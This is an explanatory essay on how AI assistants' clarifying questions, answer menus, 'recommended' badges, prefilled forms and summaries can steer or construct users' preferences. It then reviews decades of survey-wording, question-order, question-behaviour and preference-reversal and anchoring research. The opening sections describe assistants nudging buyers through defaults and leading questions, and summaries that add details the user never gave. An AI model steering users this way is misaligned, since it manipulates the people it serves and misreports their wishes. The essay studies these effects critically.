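# How AI systems can shape user preferences by asking about them

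## How AI systems ask for preferences, and why the asking matters

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions, offering choices or showing examples. Pollsters and market researchers do this for a living. AI assistants, programs that use a large language model to answer requests in ordinary language, now do it often too, mostly by asking clarifying questions about an unclear request before they answer or act. They ask because first requests tend to leave things out, and an assistant that does not ask has to guess the rest, as Zheng, Zheng and colleagues point out in *Is That Clear?* (2026).

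Researchers who study surveys and decisions have found that a question's wording, the answers offered and the preselected option can change how people respond. They have also found that people form some preferences only when asked. There is no obvious reason why questions from an AI system would be different.

### One question about hiking boots

Suppose a person tells an AI assistant that she needs hiking boots for a trip in August, in her size and not too expensive. The assistant asks, "How waterproof do the boots need to be?" and offers three answers to click: "fully waterproof" (with a "recommended" badge), "water-resistant", and "not important". She clicks the first. The assistant sums up what she needs in one line and starts searching.

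By then the assistant has settled several things that she never discussed with it. The first is which feature to consider. It asked about water but not about width, weight or tread. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) also uses hiking boots as its example: a beginner may not know that boots run narrow or wide, or that lug depth (how far the rubber studs on the sole stick out) affects which ground is safe to walk on. If nobody mentions width, it plays no part in her decision unless she thinks of it herself. Mentioning a feature can also make it matter more. According to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT focuses more on price when the user gives a budget of $30, and may focus on other things when nobody mentions price. So asking about budget makes price a criterion even for people who would not have raised it.

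The wording of "How waterproof do the boots need to be?" is also a problem, because it assumes they need to be waterproof to some degree, which she never said. That makes it a leading question, one that suggests its answer or assumes something the respondent has not said. "Will you be walking in the wet?" would have addressed the same need without the assumption.

An answer menu is the set of ready-made answers that come with a question. This one doesn't include "it depends what I give up for it", which is probably the right reply for someone who doesn't know much about boots. If the question had been about money, the price bands would also have given her an idea, rightly or wrongly, of what boots cost. An anchor is a number or example that a person sees before answering and that pulls their answer towards it.

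A person or a system also has to order the answers and decide whether one of them gets a badge. Putting the badge on "fully waterproof" makes it the default, meaning the option that takes effect, or carries the recommendation, unless the person chooses otherwise. The default is often also listed first. For example, some coding assistants are instructed to put the option they recommend first and add "(Recommended)" to its label.

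The last step is the summary. She clicked on two words, but the assistant may write "wants fully waterproof boots for wet mountain trails", adding the wet mountain trails itself. The search uses that sentence, so an error in it harms her results as much as an error in the question would, and she may never see it.

None of these choices requires a motive. Steering is the usual word for moving a person's answers or preferences, intentionally or not, towards an outcome that the system or its operator has chosen. An assistant could avoid the menu, the order and the badge by asking an open question, but it would still have to choose a subject and wording.

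### The forms of asking now in use

An open question ("What are you looking for in a boot?") leaves the user to supply both the considerations and the vocabulary. It suggests the least to her, but it takes the most effort to answer and elicits only what she already knows to mention.

Menus are easier, and they have become a standard part of the products. Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its model Claude describes a tool through which Claude stops work and asks the user one to four questions, each with two to four options. Claude writes the questions and the options. The developer's program displays them and sends back the selection, but it cannot add its own questions to that flow. Anthropic concedes that the predefined options "won't always cover what users want" and tells developers how to add an "Other" choice with a text box, but developers decide whether to include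 it. When the user picks an option, Claude receives that option's label, so unless she types something, the record of what she wants consists of words that Claude wrote.

ChatGPT has asked shoppers questions for at least a year. According to OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), the feature asked about details such as budget, who the item was for and which features mattered, then let users mark products as "More like this" or "Not interested". On its current shopping help page, OpenAI leaves more to users, telling them to include their budget and requirements and to ask for adjustments if the results look wrong. ChatGPT still seems to ask questions, though the evidence comes from a company with an interest in the matter. In *The Form Before the Answer*, Ptacek reports that his firm Rankscale, which sells brands a way to track how they appear in AI answers, collected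 7,313 ChatGPT answers to 765 buying requests in Germany, the UK and the US on 20 and 21 October 2026. Of these answers, 79.4% included a short form. Budget came up in 87.1% of the forms and brand in 0.4%.

In 86.5% of the forms counted, ChatGPT had already ticked an answer to every question. American forms for running shoes had a budget of $100 to $150 selected in 24 cases out of 27, and German ones had beginner selected in 25 out of 28. A buyer who submits the form unchanged sends ChatGPT's guesses back as her own answers, and ChatGPT uses them to write a fuller request. Ptacek interprets the ticked middle price band as the one ChatGPT steers buyers toward, but his data cannot establish that because they include only the forms, not how buyers filled them in. He also infers from the missing brand question that ChatGPT keeps the choice of brand for itself. That may be right, but people who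 care about the brand tend to name it in their original request.

A pairwise comparison shows the user two things and asks which she prefers. She doesn't need to be able to explain why, so the format is useful when people recognise what they like but can't describe it. Claude's tool has a version of this. If developers turn on previews, Claude attaches a small mock-up to options such as page layouts or colour schemes. Zheng and colleagues also wrote their clarifying questions as pairs, with a benefit and a downside for each option, so that choosing one meant accepting its downside. They had a language model draft three candidate questions for each of 18 decisions. Two researchers then rated the candidates and kept the best one for each decision. An assistant in ordinary use makes that selection in seconds, without researchers to review it.

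The fourth form is the interview, in which each question depends on the last reply. Doctors do this when they take a patient's history. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar assistant built at Google, called "Wayfinding AI", which asks about a health concern over several turns to draw out details that the person may not volunteer or know to share. One early version was instructed to ask at least four and at most ten questions before answering. A later layout showed the best answer so far in a column beside the questions, so that users could see where the conversation was heading. That should help them catch a misunderstanding, but it could also anchor what they say next. Such an interview mostly collects facts, such as where it hurts and since when, rather than preferences. An interview about preferences has the same form and the same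 difficulty, because the interviewer has to decide at every turn what to follow up and what to drop.

Models may be starting to choose among these forms themselves. Since 7 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT can automatically pick the format of a reply, mixing text, pictures and interactive elements. Two days later, OpenAI added a trial feature to Codex, its coding assistant, that drafts the user's next message. The feature is on by default, but the user has to accept the draft and then send it. The system can now write the question, the answer options and a first draft of the reply.

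### Reading a preference or making one

Whether any of this is a serious problem depends on whether the preference existed before anyone asked about it. A pre-existing preference is one the person already holds, which a question can capture accurately or inaccurately. The boot buyer's size is an example, and so, roughly, is the most she can afford. A constructed preference is one she forms while answering or choosing, rather than retrieving it from memory. If she has never thought about waterproofing, she probably formed her preference as she clicked "fully waterproof", using what was in front of her, including the badge itself.

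On the first view, she already has a preference, and a bad question measures it wrongly. The remedies are technical, such as rewording the question, shuffling the order, or dropping the badge. On the second view, the question helps create the preference it is supposed to measure. Rewording it can't recover her true answer, because she had none before she was asked. Two fair wordings might leave her wanting different boots, and neither preference would be mistaken. The designer's problem then becomes something more like responsibility for which considerations she sees, rather than accuracy.

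Psychologists and economists have long argued about how many preferences people already hold and how many they form when asked. The question doesn't need one answer for all cases, since one person's preferences about a single pair of boots can include both kinds. Saracay and colleagues sort product features by what a buyer needs before she can have a view of them. For some features, like price, she needs only a question. For others she needs to see examples, and for a third group she needs someone to explain the technical side.

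Saracay and colleagues draw on Fischhoff (1991) and Bettman and colleagues (1998), who argued that people construct preferences in the course of an interaction. In their model, however, every simulated user has a target item from the start, and that item's features determine her preferences. The conversation can uncover more or fewer of these preferences but cannot change them. The model can therefore represent a user who does not yet know what she wants, but not one whom the assistant talks into something. Preferences in the model also never fade or reverse once formed, which Saracay and colleagues list as a limitation. These simplifications are reasonable for testing whether assistants teach users well, but they make the model unsuitable for testing whether assistants mislead them.

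An OpenAI help page describes a user who has said she dislikes clowns. When she asks for funny dog costumes, ChatGPT leaves out clown outfits, though OpenAI notes that she might have been open to them. Either she already had a view on clown costumes for dogs and ChatGPT misread it, or she had none and would have formed one on seeing a picture, but ChatGPT made the choice for her by leaving them out.

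### Three outcomes and how to tell them apart

The boot buyer's click looks the same in each of the following cases.

A hiker choosing boots with an AI assistant may know from earlier trips that she likes light, unlined boots, but click "fully waterproof" because it is listed first with a badge and she is in a hurry. This is response bias, a distorted report of a preference that hasn't changed. Or she may arrive wanting light boots, conclude from the badge that sensible hikers wear waterproof ones, and still want waterproof boots in the shop next week. This is preference change, a change in what a person wants that shows up in later answers or choices. Or she may arrive with no preference. The assistant explains that a waterproof lining keeps rain out but holds sweat in and dries slowly, and asks what weather she expects. She thinks of rain and chooses waterproof boots. In this case, the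 assistant has helped her form a preference.

To tell these apart, one has to ask her again later, in neutral words and after she has heard everything relevant, and see whether her answer persists. Neutral wording removes the badge and the assumption, so an answer that then reverts was most likely response bias. Delay removes the influence of whatever was merely fresh in her mind. Full information matters most for separating help from persuasion, since both can leave her with a firm wish a week later. If she drops the waterproof boots when she learns about the sweat, the assistant had swayed her by leaving that out.

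With a single buyer the test is hard to run, because nobody knows what she would have said to a different question. Researchers get round this with a split-ballot experiment, randomly giving people different versions of a question and comparing the answers. Because the groups are random, a gap too large to be luck is a question effect, meaning a difference in answers caused by how the question was asked rather than by who was asked. In an invented example, 60 of 100 people choose "fully waterproof" when it carries the badge, and 40 of 100 choose it when the badge is on "not important". If the 20-point gap vanishes as soon as both groups get the same plain question, the badge distorted what people reported. If the gap is still there a week later, the badge probably changed what they wanted. If the gap lasts the week but closes once both groups read about linings, it depended on their not knowing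 about them. When a question helps people form a preference, fewer say "don't know" than before, and their new answers hold up when checked later.

The test has weaknesses. People remember what they said and like to be consistent, so a lasting answer can be a habit of speech. A later choice with money at stake is better evidence than a repeated click. An answer that fades may have been a real preference for ten minutes, which is long enough to make a purchase. And if people construct preferences when asked, they also do so when the question is neutral. "Neutral" can then only mean a wording that favours none of the answers, which researchers can check to some extent by trying several wordings.

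Each of the nine cases below isolates one way in which asking shapes an answer. They were chosen because someone had measured the effect or, in the last case, proposed a rule to limit it. The cases run from opinion polls and choice experiments, which involve no AI, to AI interviewers, writing aids and shopping assistants.

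## Wording and order in opinion surveys

Even pollsters, who usually have nothing to sell, get different answers to questions that seem to ask the same thing. Researchers have known this since at least 1940 from split-ballot experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question.

Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* lists some ways to divide a sample. The interviewer can alternate versions between respondents, flip a coin, use the last digit of the phone number, or let a computer choose. The larger the sample, the smaller the gap between the two groups' answers needs to be before luck is an unlikely explanation. With 500 people in each half, luck alone will produce a gap of more than about six percentage points only one time in twenty. Because each person hears only one version, the researcher learns that the groups differ but not which individuals would have answered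 the other version differently.

### Forbidding and not allowing

Most later work goes back to an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941. His interviewers asked half of an American sample, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half heard the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Not allowing a speech is logically the same as forbidding it, yet 75% would not allow such speeches and only 54% would forbid them. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) gives Rugg's figures as 62% and 46%. Both pairs can be right if roughly one person in six had no opinion and the higher figures leave those people out. The gap between the two wordings is 21 points in the first pair and 16 in the second.

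Interest in such experiments then lapsed. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, attributed this partly to the fact that many of the questions tested were one-offs, so nobody could tell what the results meant for other surveys. They concentrated on choices that every survey designer has to make, and their data collection, *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980*, contains more than 200 experiments from 34 surveys. They also repeated Rugg's pair of questions. By the 1970s far fewer Americans wanted to stop speeches against democracy, but responses to the two wordings still differed by about 20 percentage points.

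Other researchers have found the gap in West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, though not everywhere they looked. Frankovic, then director of surveys at CBS News, reports two examples from the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. On marriage between blacks and whites, 19% said the law should forbid it and 32% said the law should not allow it. On a speech by an "admitted communist", the shares were nearly the same, with 34% saying they would forbid it and 35% saying they would not allow it.

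There are three explanations of the gap. Rugg suggested that the word "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties easier to see, so some people who would not allow the speeches are still unwilling to forbid them. Hippler and Schwarz, in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, proposed instead that the gap comes from people who don't much care. Someone indifferent to the speeches wants neither to forbid nor to endorse them, so she says "no" to either question. Rugg's numbers are consistent with this but don't test it, because one can always choose a share of indifferent people that makes the sums work. For example, if 25% wanted to allow the speeches, 54% wanted to forbid them and 21% were indifferent, 75% would say "no" to the "allow" question and 54% would say "yes" to the "forbid" question. The evidence for this explanation comes from Hippler and Schwarz's four experiments with 1,008 German adults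 and from *The Forbid-Not Allow Asymmetry*, a smaller Flemish replication with about 300 housewives.

The third explanation is about what "yes" and "no" mean. In *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, Holleman (1999) concluded that the two verbs lead people to express the same attitude differently rather than consult different attitudes. She reached the same result in ten further experiments, reported in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*. A "yes" to forbidding is a strong statement that people with a mild objection don't feel entitled to make, but they can comfortably say "no" to allowing. This is compatible with Hippler and Schwarz, since indifferent people are the extreme case of those whose objection is too mild for a ban.

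If Holleman is right, Rugg's gap is response bias as the previous section defined it. The wording would not have changed anyone's opinion of the speeches, and the two halves of the sample would have reported the same spread of opinion in words of different strength. A pollster who announced that "three quarters of Americans want to ban such speeches" would be wrong, even though every respondent had answered sincerely.

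The verb in a survey question may also affect how people respond to arguments they read afterwards. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes three experiments in Poland with 655 people in total. Participants stated their attitude to something like barbecuing in public parks, in terms of either forbidding it or allowing it, then read arguments on both sides and stated their attitude again. Those asked about forbidding changed their attitudes more, apparently because they judged the arguments against their own view more even-handedly. The first experiment used students recruited over social media, and attitudes stated minutes after reading may not last. Still, the wording seems to have changed how open people were to changing their minds, and correcting the survey answers afterwards could not undo that.

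### Four steps from question to answer

*The Psychology of Survey Response* (Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski, 2000) gives the standard account of how people answer survey questions. Respondents first interpret the question, then recall relevant material, such as facts, feelings and things they heard recently, and form a judgment from it. They then fit that judgment to one of the available answers, and may adjust it to be polite or consistent. This can all happen in a few seconds, and respondents rarely notice the steps. Wording can interfere with any of them.

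Holleman places the forbid/allow effect at the step where respondents map their opinion onto an answer. Changing the name of a thing affects an earlier step. Rasinski (1988), in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, analysed experiments from three years of the General Social Survey, which asked whether the country spent too little, too much or about the right amount on various problems. In 1985, 17.5% of men and 21.7% of women said it spent too little on "welfare". When the question named "assistance to the poor" instead, the figures were 66.6% and 64.0%. Tom Smith, who had found the same difference in the 1984 data, suggested that "welfare" makes people think of waste and undeserving recipients, and "the poor" of people in need. On this account, respondents understood somewhat different questions, recalled different things and answered honestly, so it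 would be odd to say that either wording distorted a single underlying view of welfare.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman developed the idea of retrieval further in a 1992 article, *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, arguing that most people have no fully formed opinion on most political issues. Instead, people have a set of considerations, many of them conflicting, and answer an interviewer's question using whichever ones come to mind most readily. Which ones come to mind depends partly on chance and partly on what the person has recently heard or thought about.

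Suppose a woman has ten considerations about a planned road, six in favour and four against, and she answers according to the majority of the first three that come to mind. If they come to mind at random, she will say she is against the road one time in three, even though her beliefs haven't changed. If the interviewer has just asked about traffic noise, so that one of her objections is certain to be among the three, the chance that she answers "against" rises to 58%.

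On this view, a single survey answer is partly pre-existing and partly constructed, because people form it during the interview from considerations they already held. The view also explains why people can contradict themselves from one month to the next without being careless or dishonest, and without having changed their minds.

### Order and agreement

The best-known order effect closely resembles the example of the road. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley's interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let in reporters from communist countries and let them send home the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 36% said yes. When it followed a question about whether communist countries should let in American reporters, which nearly everyone favoured, 73% said yes. The earlier question affected retrieval, because it brought to mind fairness, which people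 might not otherwise have considered. It also affected judgment, because people who had claimed a right for their own side wanted their second answer to agree with their first.

Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 36 samples with 6,344 participants, as part of a project that tested 13 effects. They replaced the communist bloc with North Korea or another suitable country. The order effect was 0.30 on Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two groups relative to the spread within them. Where opinion is about evenly divided, that is a gap of about 15 percentage points. Only 36% of the individual samples showed the effect clearly, but most had around 100 people, too few to detect a gap of that size reliably. Klein and colleagues list the 1948 effect as 0.16, which seems too small for a jump from 36% to 73%, so the effect has more likely shrunk than grown.

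Neither order is obviously correct. People who heard the fairness question first had considered something relevant, so their answers may be better by the standard of full information. An interviewer who leaves that question out influences the answer less but gets a less considered one.

Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to a statement regardless of what it claims, arises mostly in the mapping step. Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, report a test from the General Social Survey. Half the sample said whether they agreed that "Most men are better suited emotionally for politics than are most women". The other half chose whether men are better suited, women are better suited, or the two are equally suited. In 1974, 47.0% agreed with the statement, but only 33.1% picked the same view from the list. In 1982, the figures were 37.7% and 24.4%.

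In 1982 the gap was 22 points among people who had not finished high school and only 4 points among those with some college. That is roughly what one would expect if people who find the question hard or the interviewer intimidating tend to agree because it is easier. But the comparison doesn't isolate yes-saying, because the longer version also mentions that men and women might be equally suited, and some people may have chosen that answer only because the interviewer had reminded them of it.

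Results from both versions fell by about nine points between 1974 and 1982, so a researcher who used either one consistently would have reached the same conclusion about change over time. Schuman and Scott caution that this will not hold for every kind of wording effect. Where it does hold, claims about whether a view is becoming more common are safer than claims about how many people hold it.

### Opinions on things that do not exist

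In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues published what is probably the most quoted result in this literature. They asked people in the Cincinnati area whether they agreed that the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist, should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion. When the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion on the matter, most of these answers disappeared.

Schuman and Presser, who ran similar tests with real but obscure bills, suggested that people assume an interviewer is asking about something real, so they guess from the name what it is and give their opinion of that. Someone who distrusts the government and thinks the "Public Affairs Act" means more government may say "repeal it", which expresses a real attitude, though toward a law she has imagined. On the four-step account, she goes wrong at the first step but does the other three sensibly.

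The same thing happens with subjects that do exist. In the 1974 General Social Survey, interviewers asked whether local courts dealt "too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals". Half the respondents were also asked, "or don't you think you have enough information about the courts to say?" Of those, 29.0% said they didn't know, compared with 6.8% of the other half. So about 22 people in every hundred gave an opinion only when the question assumed they had one.

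Schuman and Scott found, though, that the balance of opinion hardly changed. Among people who gave a view, 84% said "not harshly enough" in the short version and 85% in the version with the way out. If the extra 22 had answered at random, the short version would have shown a more even split. Most of them presumably had a leaning about crime, even if they knew nothing about their courts, and the question turned it into an opinion. An assistant that asks a beginner how stiff she wants the soles of her boots, without offering "I don't know" as an option, is likely to get a similar answer, which reflects some leaning of hers but is a weak basis for choosing a boot.

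### When asking changes what people do

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman showed that a question can also affect what people do later. His assistants phoned residents of Bloomington, Indiana, and asked them to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Nearly half said they would. A few days later a different caller asked them to do it, and 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had not made a prediction.

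In a 1993 study of a consumer panel of more than 40,000 households, Vicki Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein found that asking people about their plans to buy a product could affect their purchases. Within six months, 3.3% of the households asked about buying a car had bought one, compared with 2.4% of those not asked. For personal computers, the rates were about 4.5% and 3.8%. Among households with little intention of buying a computer, repeated questions seem to have lowered purchases. This suggests that the questions strengthened people's existing leanings, whether for or against buying. The results leave open whether being asked made people want a car more or only made them buy one sooner than they otherwise would have.

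Later researchers have pooled many such experiments, and the more careful the pooling, the smaller the effect.

| Meta-analysis | Average effect (in units comparable to Cohen's d) | Rough gap where half would act anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wood and colleagues, 2016 (116 published tests) | 0.24 | 12 points |
| Wilding and colleagues, 2016 (94 tests) | 0.14 | 7 points |
| Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015 (randomised trials on health behaviour) | 0.09 | 4 to 5 points |

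Publication bias probably inflates even these figures. Journals prefer positive results, so experiments in which the question had no effect tend to go unpublished. Consistent with this, Wilding and colleagues found smaller effects in the better controlled studies. The voting experiments fit the same pattern. In 1987 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported that asking students whether they expected to vote raised turnout by some 25 percentage points, in a sample of only about sixty. Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich repeated the experiment with a much larger sample and reported in 2003 that they had found no effect.

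The effect is most likely real but small. It hardly matters in a single conversation, but when a company asks millions of people what they plan to buy, a rise of even one purchase in a hundred adds up to a lot of sales, without any slanted wording.

### Whether strong opinions resist

Frankovic writes that double-digit differences between wordings are "the exception, and not the rule". CBS News and *The New York Times* routinely test alternative wordings, and in the recent tests she describes, it made no difference whether the question said "Rudy" or "Rudolph" Giuliani. Early in the Iraq war, more Americans thought it worth the cost when the question mentioned removing Saddam Hussein than when it mentioned the result of the war. Later the difference mostly went away, perhaps because people had made up their minds. Rasinski's data also support her point. Only five of the eleven spending issues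 with two or more wordings in all three years showed a consistent effect.

Researchers usually add that the large effects occur where people have no firm view, so the opinions that matter most are safe. This has held up fairly well for forbid/allow questions. Hippler and Schwarz traced the gap between the two wordings to indifferent people, and a pooled analysis, *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010), also found that attitude strength matters, though the size of the gap varies greatly from one question to another.

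In 1988 Jon Krosnick and Howard Schuman reviewed 27 wording and order experiments in which respondents had also said how important the issue was to them, how strongly they felt or how certain they were. People with strong views were about as susceptible to these effects as everyone else. The main exception was that people with weak views were more likely to choose a middle answer when there was one. Ten years later Howard Lavine and colleagues reported that strong attitudes do resist order effects when several measures of strength are combined into one index. Whether strong views protect people from these effects therefore depends partly on how researchers measure strength, and asking people once how much they care may be a poor way to do it.

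Rasinski's experiments are harder to explain as wording swaying the unsure, which should affect people with little education and political moderates the most. In 1984, 17.9% of respondents with some college thought the country spent too little on "assistance to big cities", while 51.0% thought it spent too little on "solving the problems of big cities", a gap of 33 points. The gap was 19 points among people who had not finished high school. In 1985, conservatives were 24 points more favourable to "dealing with drug addiction" than to "drug rehabilitation", while moderates' answers barely changed. Education and ideology are rough measures of how firm someone's opinions are, and a subgroup result from a single year can mislead. But the pattern makes sense if wording affects how people understand a question and what they recall when answering it. The word "rehabilitation" brings more to mind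 for a conservative with settled views about government programmes than for someone who has never thought about them.

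## Choosing and pricing give different preferences

In most of the experiments described so far, different people heard different wordings. But one person can also contradict herself across two clear questions, when she has to choose between two things in one and price each of them in the other. In 1971 two psychologists in Oregon described pairs of gambles for which many people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other.

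### A safe bet and a long shot

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The expected value of a bet is its average payoff over many plays, found by multiplying each result by its probability and adding the products. It is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 for the safe bet and 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94 for the long shot. Since these are nearly equal, a cautious person would take the safe bet and someone who enjoys gambling would take the long shot. Either choice is reasonable, but each person should also want more money to give up the bet they prefer.

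In the first experiment, 173 male students chose one bet from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they later asked more for the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they asked more for the safe bet only 6% of the time. Two later experiments changed the kind of price and the stakes.

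| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the safe bet higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 173 students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness doesn't explain this. If everyone had one true ranking of the bets and sometimes slipped in reporting it, the slips would go both ways about equally often, because the choices split roughly in half. Lichtenstein and Slovic also showed that such a model can't fit their results. If p is the probability that a person really prefers the safe bet, p × (1 − p) can be at most 0.25, but their results would require about 0.27 or more in each experiment. Indifference doesn't explain it either. Students who chose the safe bet and then reversed had rated the strength of that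 preference 3.10 on average, on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), compared with 3.06 for those who stayed consistent.

Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually not far enough. The safe bet's $4 prize needs almost no adjusting because the win is nearly certain, but the long shot's $16 prize needs a lot. A choice has no such starting point, and people can compare the two bets feature by feature. The second experiment, with 49 pairs, supports this. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this was almost uncorrelated with which bet they chose (−0.03). The possible losses strongly affected choices but not prices. Asking for a price therefore made the prize matter more, even though the question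 was neutrally worded.

The third experiment ended with interviews in which the experimenter tried to talk people out of their reversals. If gentle persuasion failed, he described a money pump, a series of trades that each seem acceptable but together lose money. Suppose a man prices the long shot at $7 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter sells him the long shot for $7, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys that back for $4. The man has lost $3 and has neither bet, so the experimenter can start again. Of the 11 men interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about the money pump. Two refused, saying both answers expressed their true feelings. Since nine men changed an answer, one of their original answers might have been wrong, though the experimenter was pressing them quite hard.

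### An attempt to make the effect go away

This result threatened much of economic theory, which assumes that people choose what they value most. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed ways the reversal might be an artefact. Imaginary money might have given people no reason to think, people who had already won something might have become bolder, or people might have named high selling prices from a habit of haggling. Participants might also have suspected the earlier experimenters of deceiving them because they were psychologists.

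The participants were students from economics and political science classes, who chose between pairs of bets and also priced each bet. One group got a flat fee. For the other group, the experimenters drew one decision at random at the end and carried it out, so winnings didn't build up between decisions and any answer could determine the payout. Participants could also say they didn't care which bet they got.

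To get honest prices, Grether and Plott used a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had published in 1964 and that most later experiments in this field also use. The owner of a ticket names her lowest price, and then a random device produces an offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells for the amount of the offer. Otherwise she keeps the ticket. Her best answer is what the ticket is worth to her. Suppose that is $5. If she asks for $6, she could miss a chance to sell for $5.50, and if she asks for $4, she could have to sell for $4.50.

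The reversals persisted in both groups. Among people who had chosen the safe bet, 56% of the flat-fee group and 70% of the group whose decisions counted then priced the long shot higher. Reversals in the other direction stayed at little more than one in ten. The effect also persisted in a second experiment, in which some people named an amount as good as the bet with no mention of selling. Grether and Plott reported that their own hypothesis had failed, though they saw no better theory to replace it.

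The pricing procedure guarantees honest answers only if people treat risks as the standard theory assumes, and Collins and James (2015) note that experimenters usually compare choices with this one kind of price. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman avoided this problem by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $7. If she would rather have $5 in cash than the long shot, then her $7 price was too high, judged by her own choices. Nearly two thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the long shot in this way, and about a tenth came from circular preferences.

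This mostly fits response bias, because people's choices agreed with one another but not with their prices. That doesn't prove that the choices reflect people's true preferences, but it gives someone who has to rely on one of the two answers some reason to rely on the choice.

### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

If people set a price by adjusting from a starting number, that number can be unrelated to the product. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) showed 55 MBA students six products with an average shop price of about $70. The students turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy each product for that amount, and then named the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to a real purchase.

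The fifth of the class with the lowest numbers offered an average of $16 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the highest offered $56. For an ordinary bottle of wine, the averages were $8.64 and $27.91. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. They knew which product they preferred but not how much it was worth to them in dollars. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the first price in a series is largely accidental and the later ones are consistent with it.

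The other experiments used an unpleasant noise instead of products, because a noise has no market price and people can hear it before they set a price. In one experiment with 132 people, one group first considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, another considered 50 cents, and a third considered no sum. The groups then asked for an average of 40, 60 and 44 cents, respectively. The gap between the 10-cent and 50-cent groups did not shrink over nine rounds, and it remained when Ariely and colleagues made the noises ten times longer and the payments ten times larger. Order also affected the prices. People asked for $5.16 to hear ten minutes of noise when they priced that length first, and $7.15 when they had already priced two shorter ones.

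At the end of the experiment with the larger payments, the 90 participants ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The starting number had no effect on these rankings. So the number changed what people charged for the noise, but not how much they disliked it, at least compared with other annoyances.

Later experimenters who tried to repeat the result with ordinary goods mostly found much less.

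| Study | Source of the number | Average price in the top fifth, relative to the bottom fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ariely and colleagues, 55 buyers | Social security number | 2.2 to 3.5 times |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, 79 sellers | Computer | 1.1 to 1.4 times for five goods, about 3 times for one |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, 78 buyers | Computer | 0.7 to 1.5 times |
| Ioannidis and colleagues, 316 sellers | The person's own dice rolls | 1.07 times |

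*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) also tested the procedure on simple lotteries and found no effect. The most precise test is in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020). Each participant rolled a ten-sided die twice to get a price between €0 and €9.90, then named a selling price for a bottle of wine. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised the selling price by about two cents, and the data rule out an effect much larger than 14 cents.

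The noise experiments are harder to judge. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of them and estimated a smaller effect, with a Cohen's d of 0.26 compared with 0.94 in the original. The psychologists who run Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected that the repeat was too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a sizeable one. The uncertainty around the 0.26 estimate extended up to 0.64.

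Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, disagreed with the sceptics. They tested 392 students, varying whether the number came from a social security card or a computer and whether the setting was a classroom or a laboratory. They found strong effects throughout, about midway between the earlier results, and these differences in procedure did not explain why those results disagreed. The effects seemed to depend instead on whether the numbers fell within the range of prices that people found plausible. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis covering 2,601 effect sizes from all kinds of numerical judgment, reports a large average difference of 0.825 between high and low anchors. It also reports weaker or absent effects where the numbers were random or people had money at stake.

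So a number rolled on a die probably has little effect on the price people put on a familiar product. A shopping assistant's question about budget is more likely to affect it, because the price ranges it offers are plausible and seem to be based on knowledge of the market.

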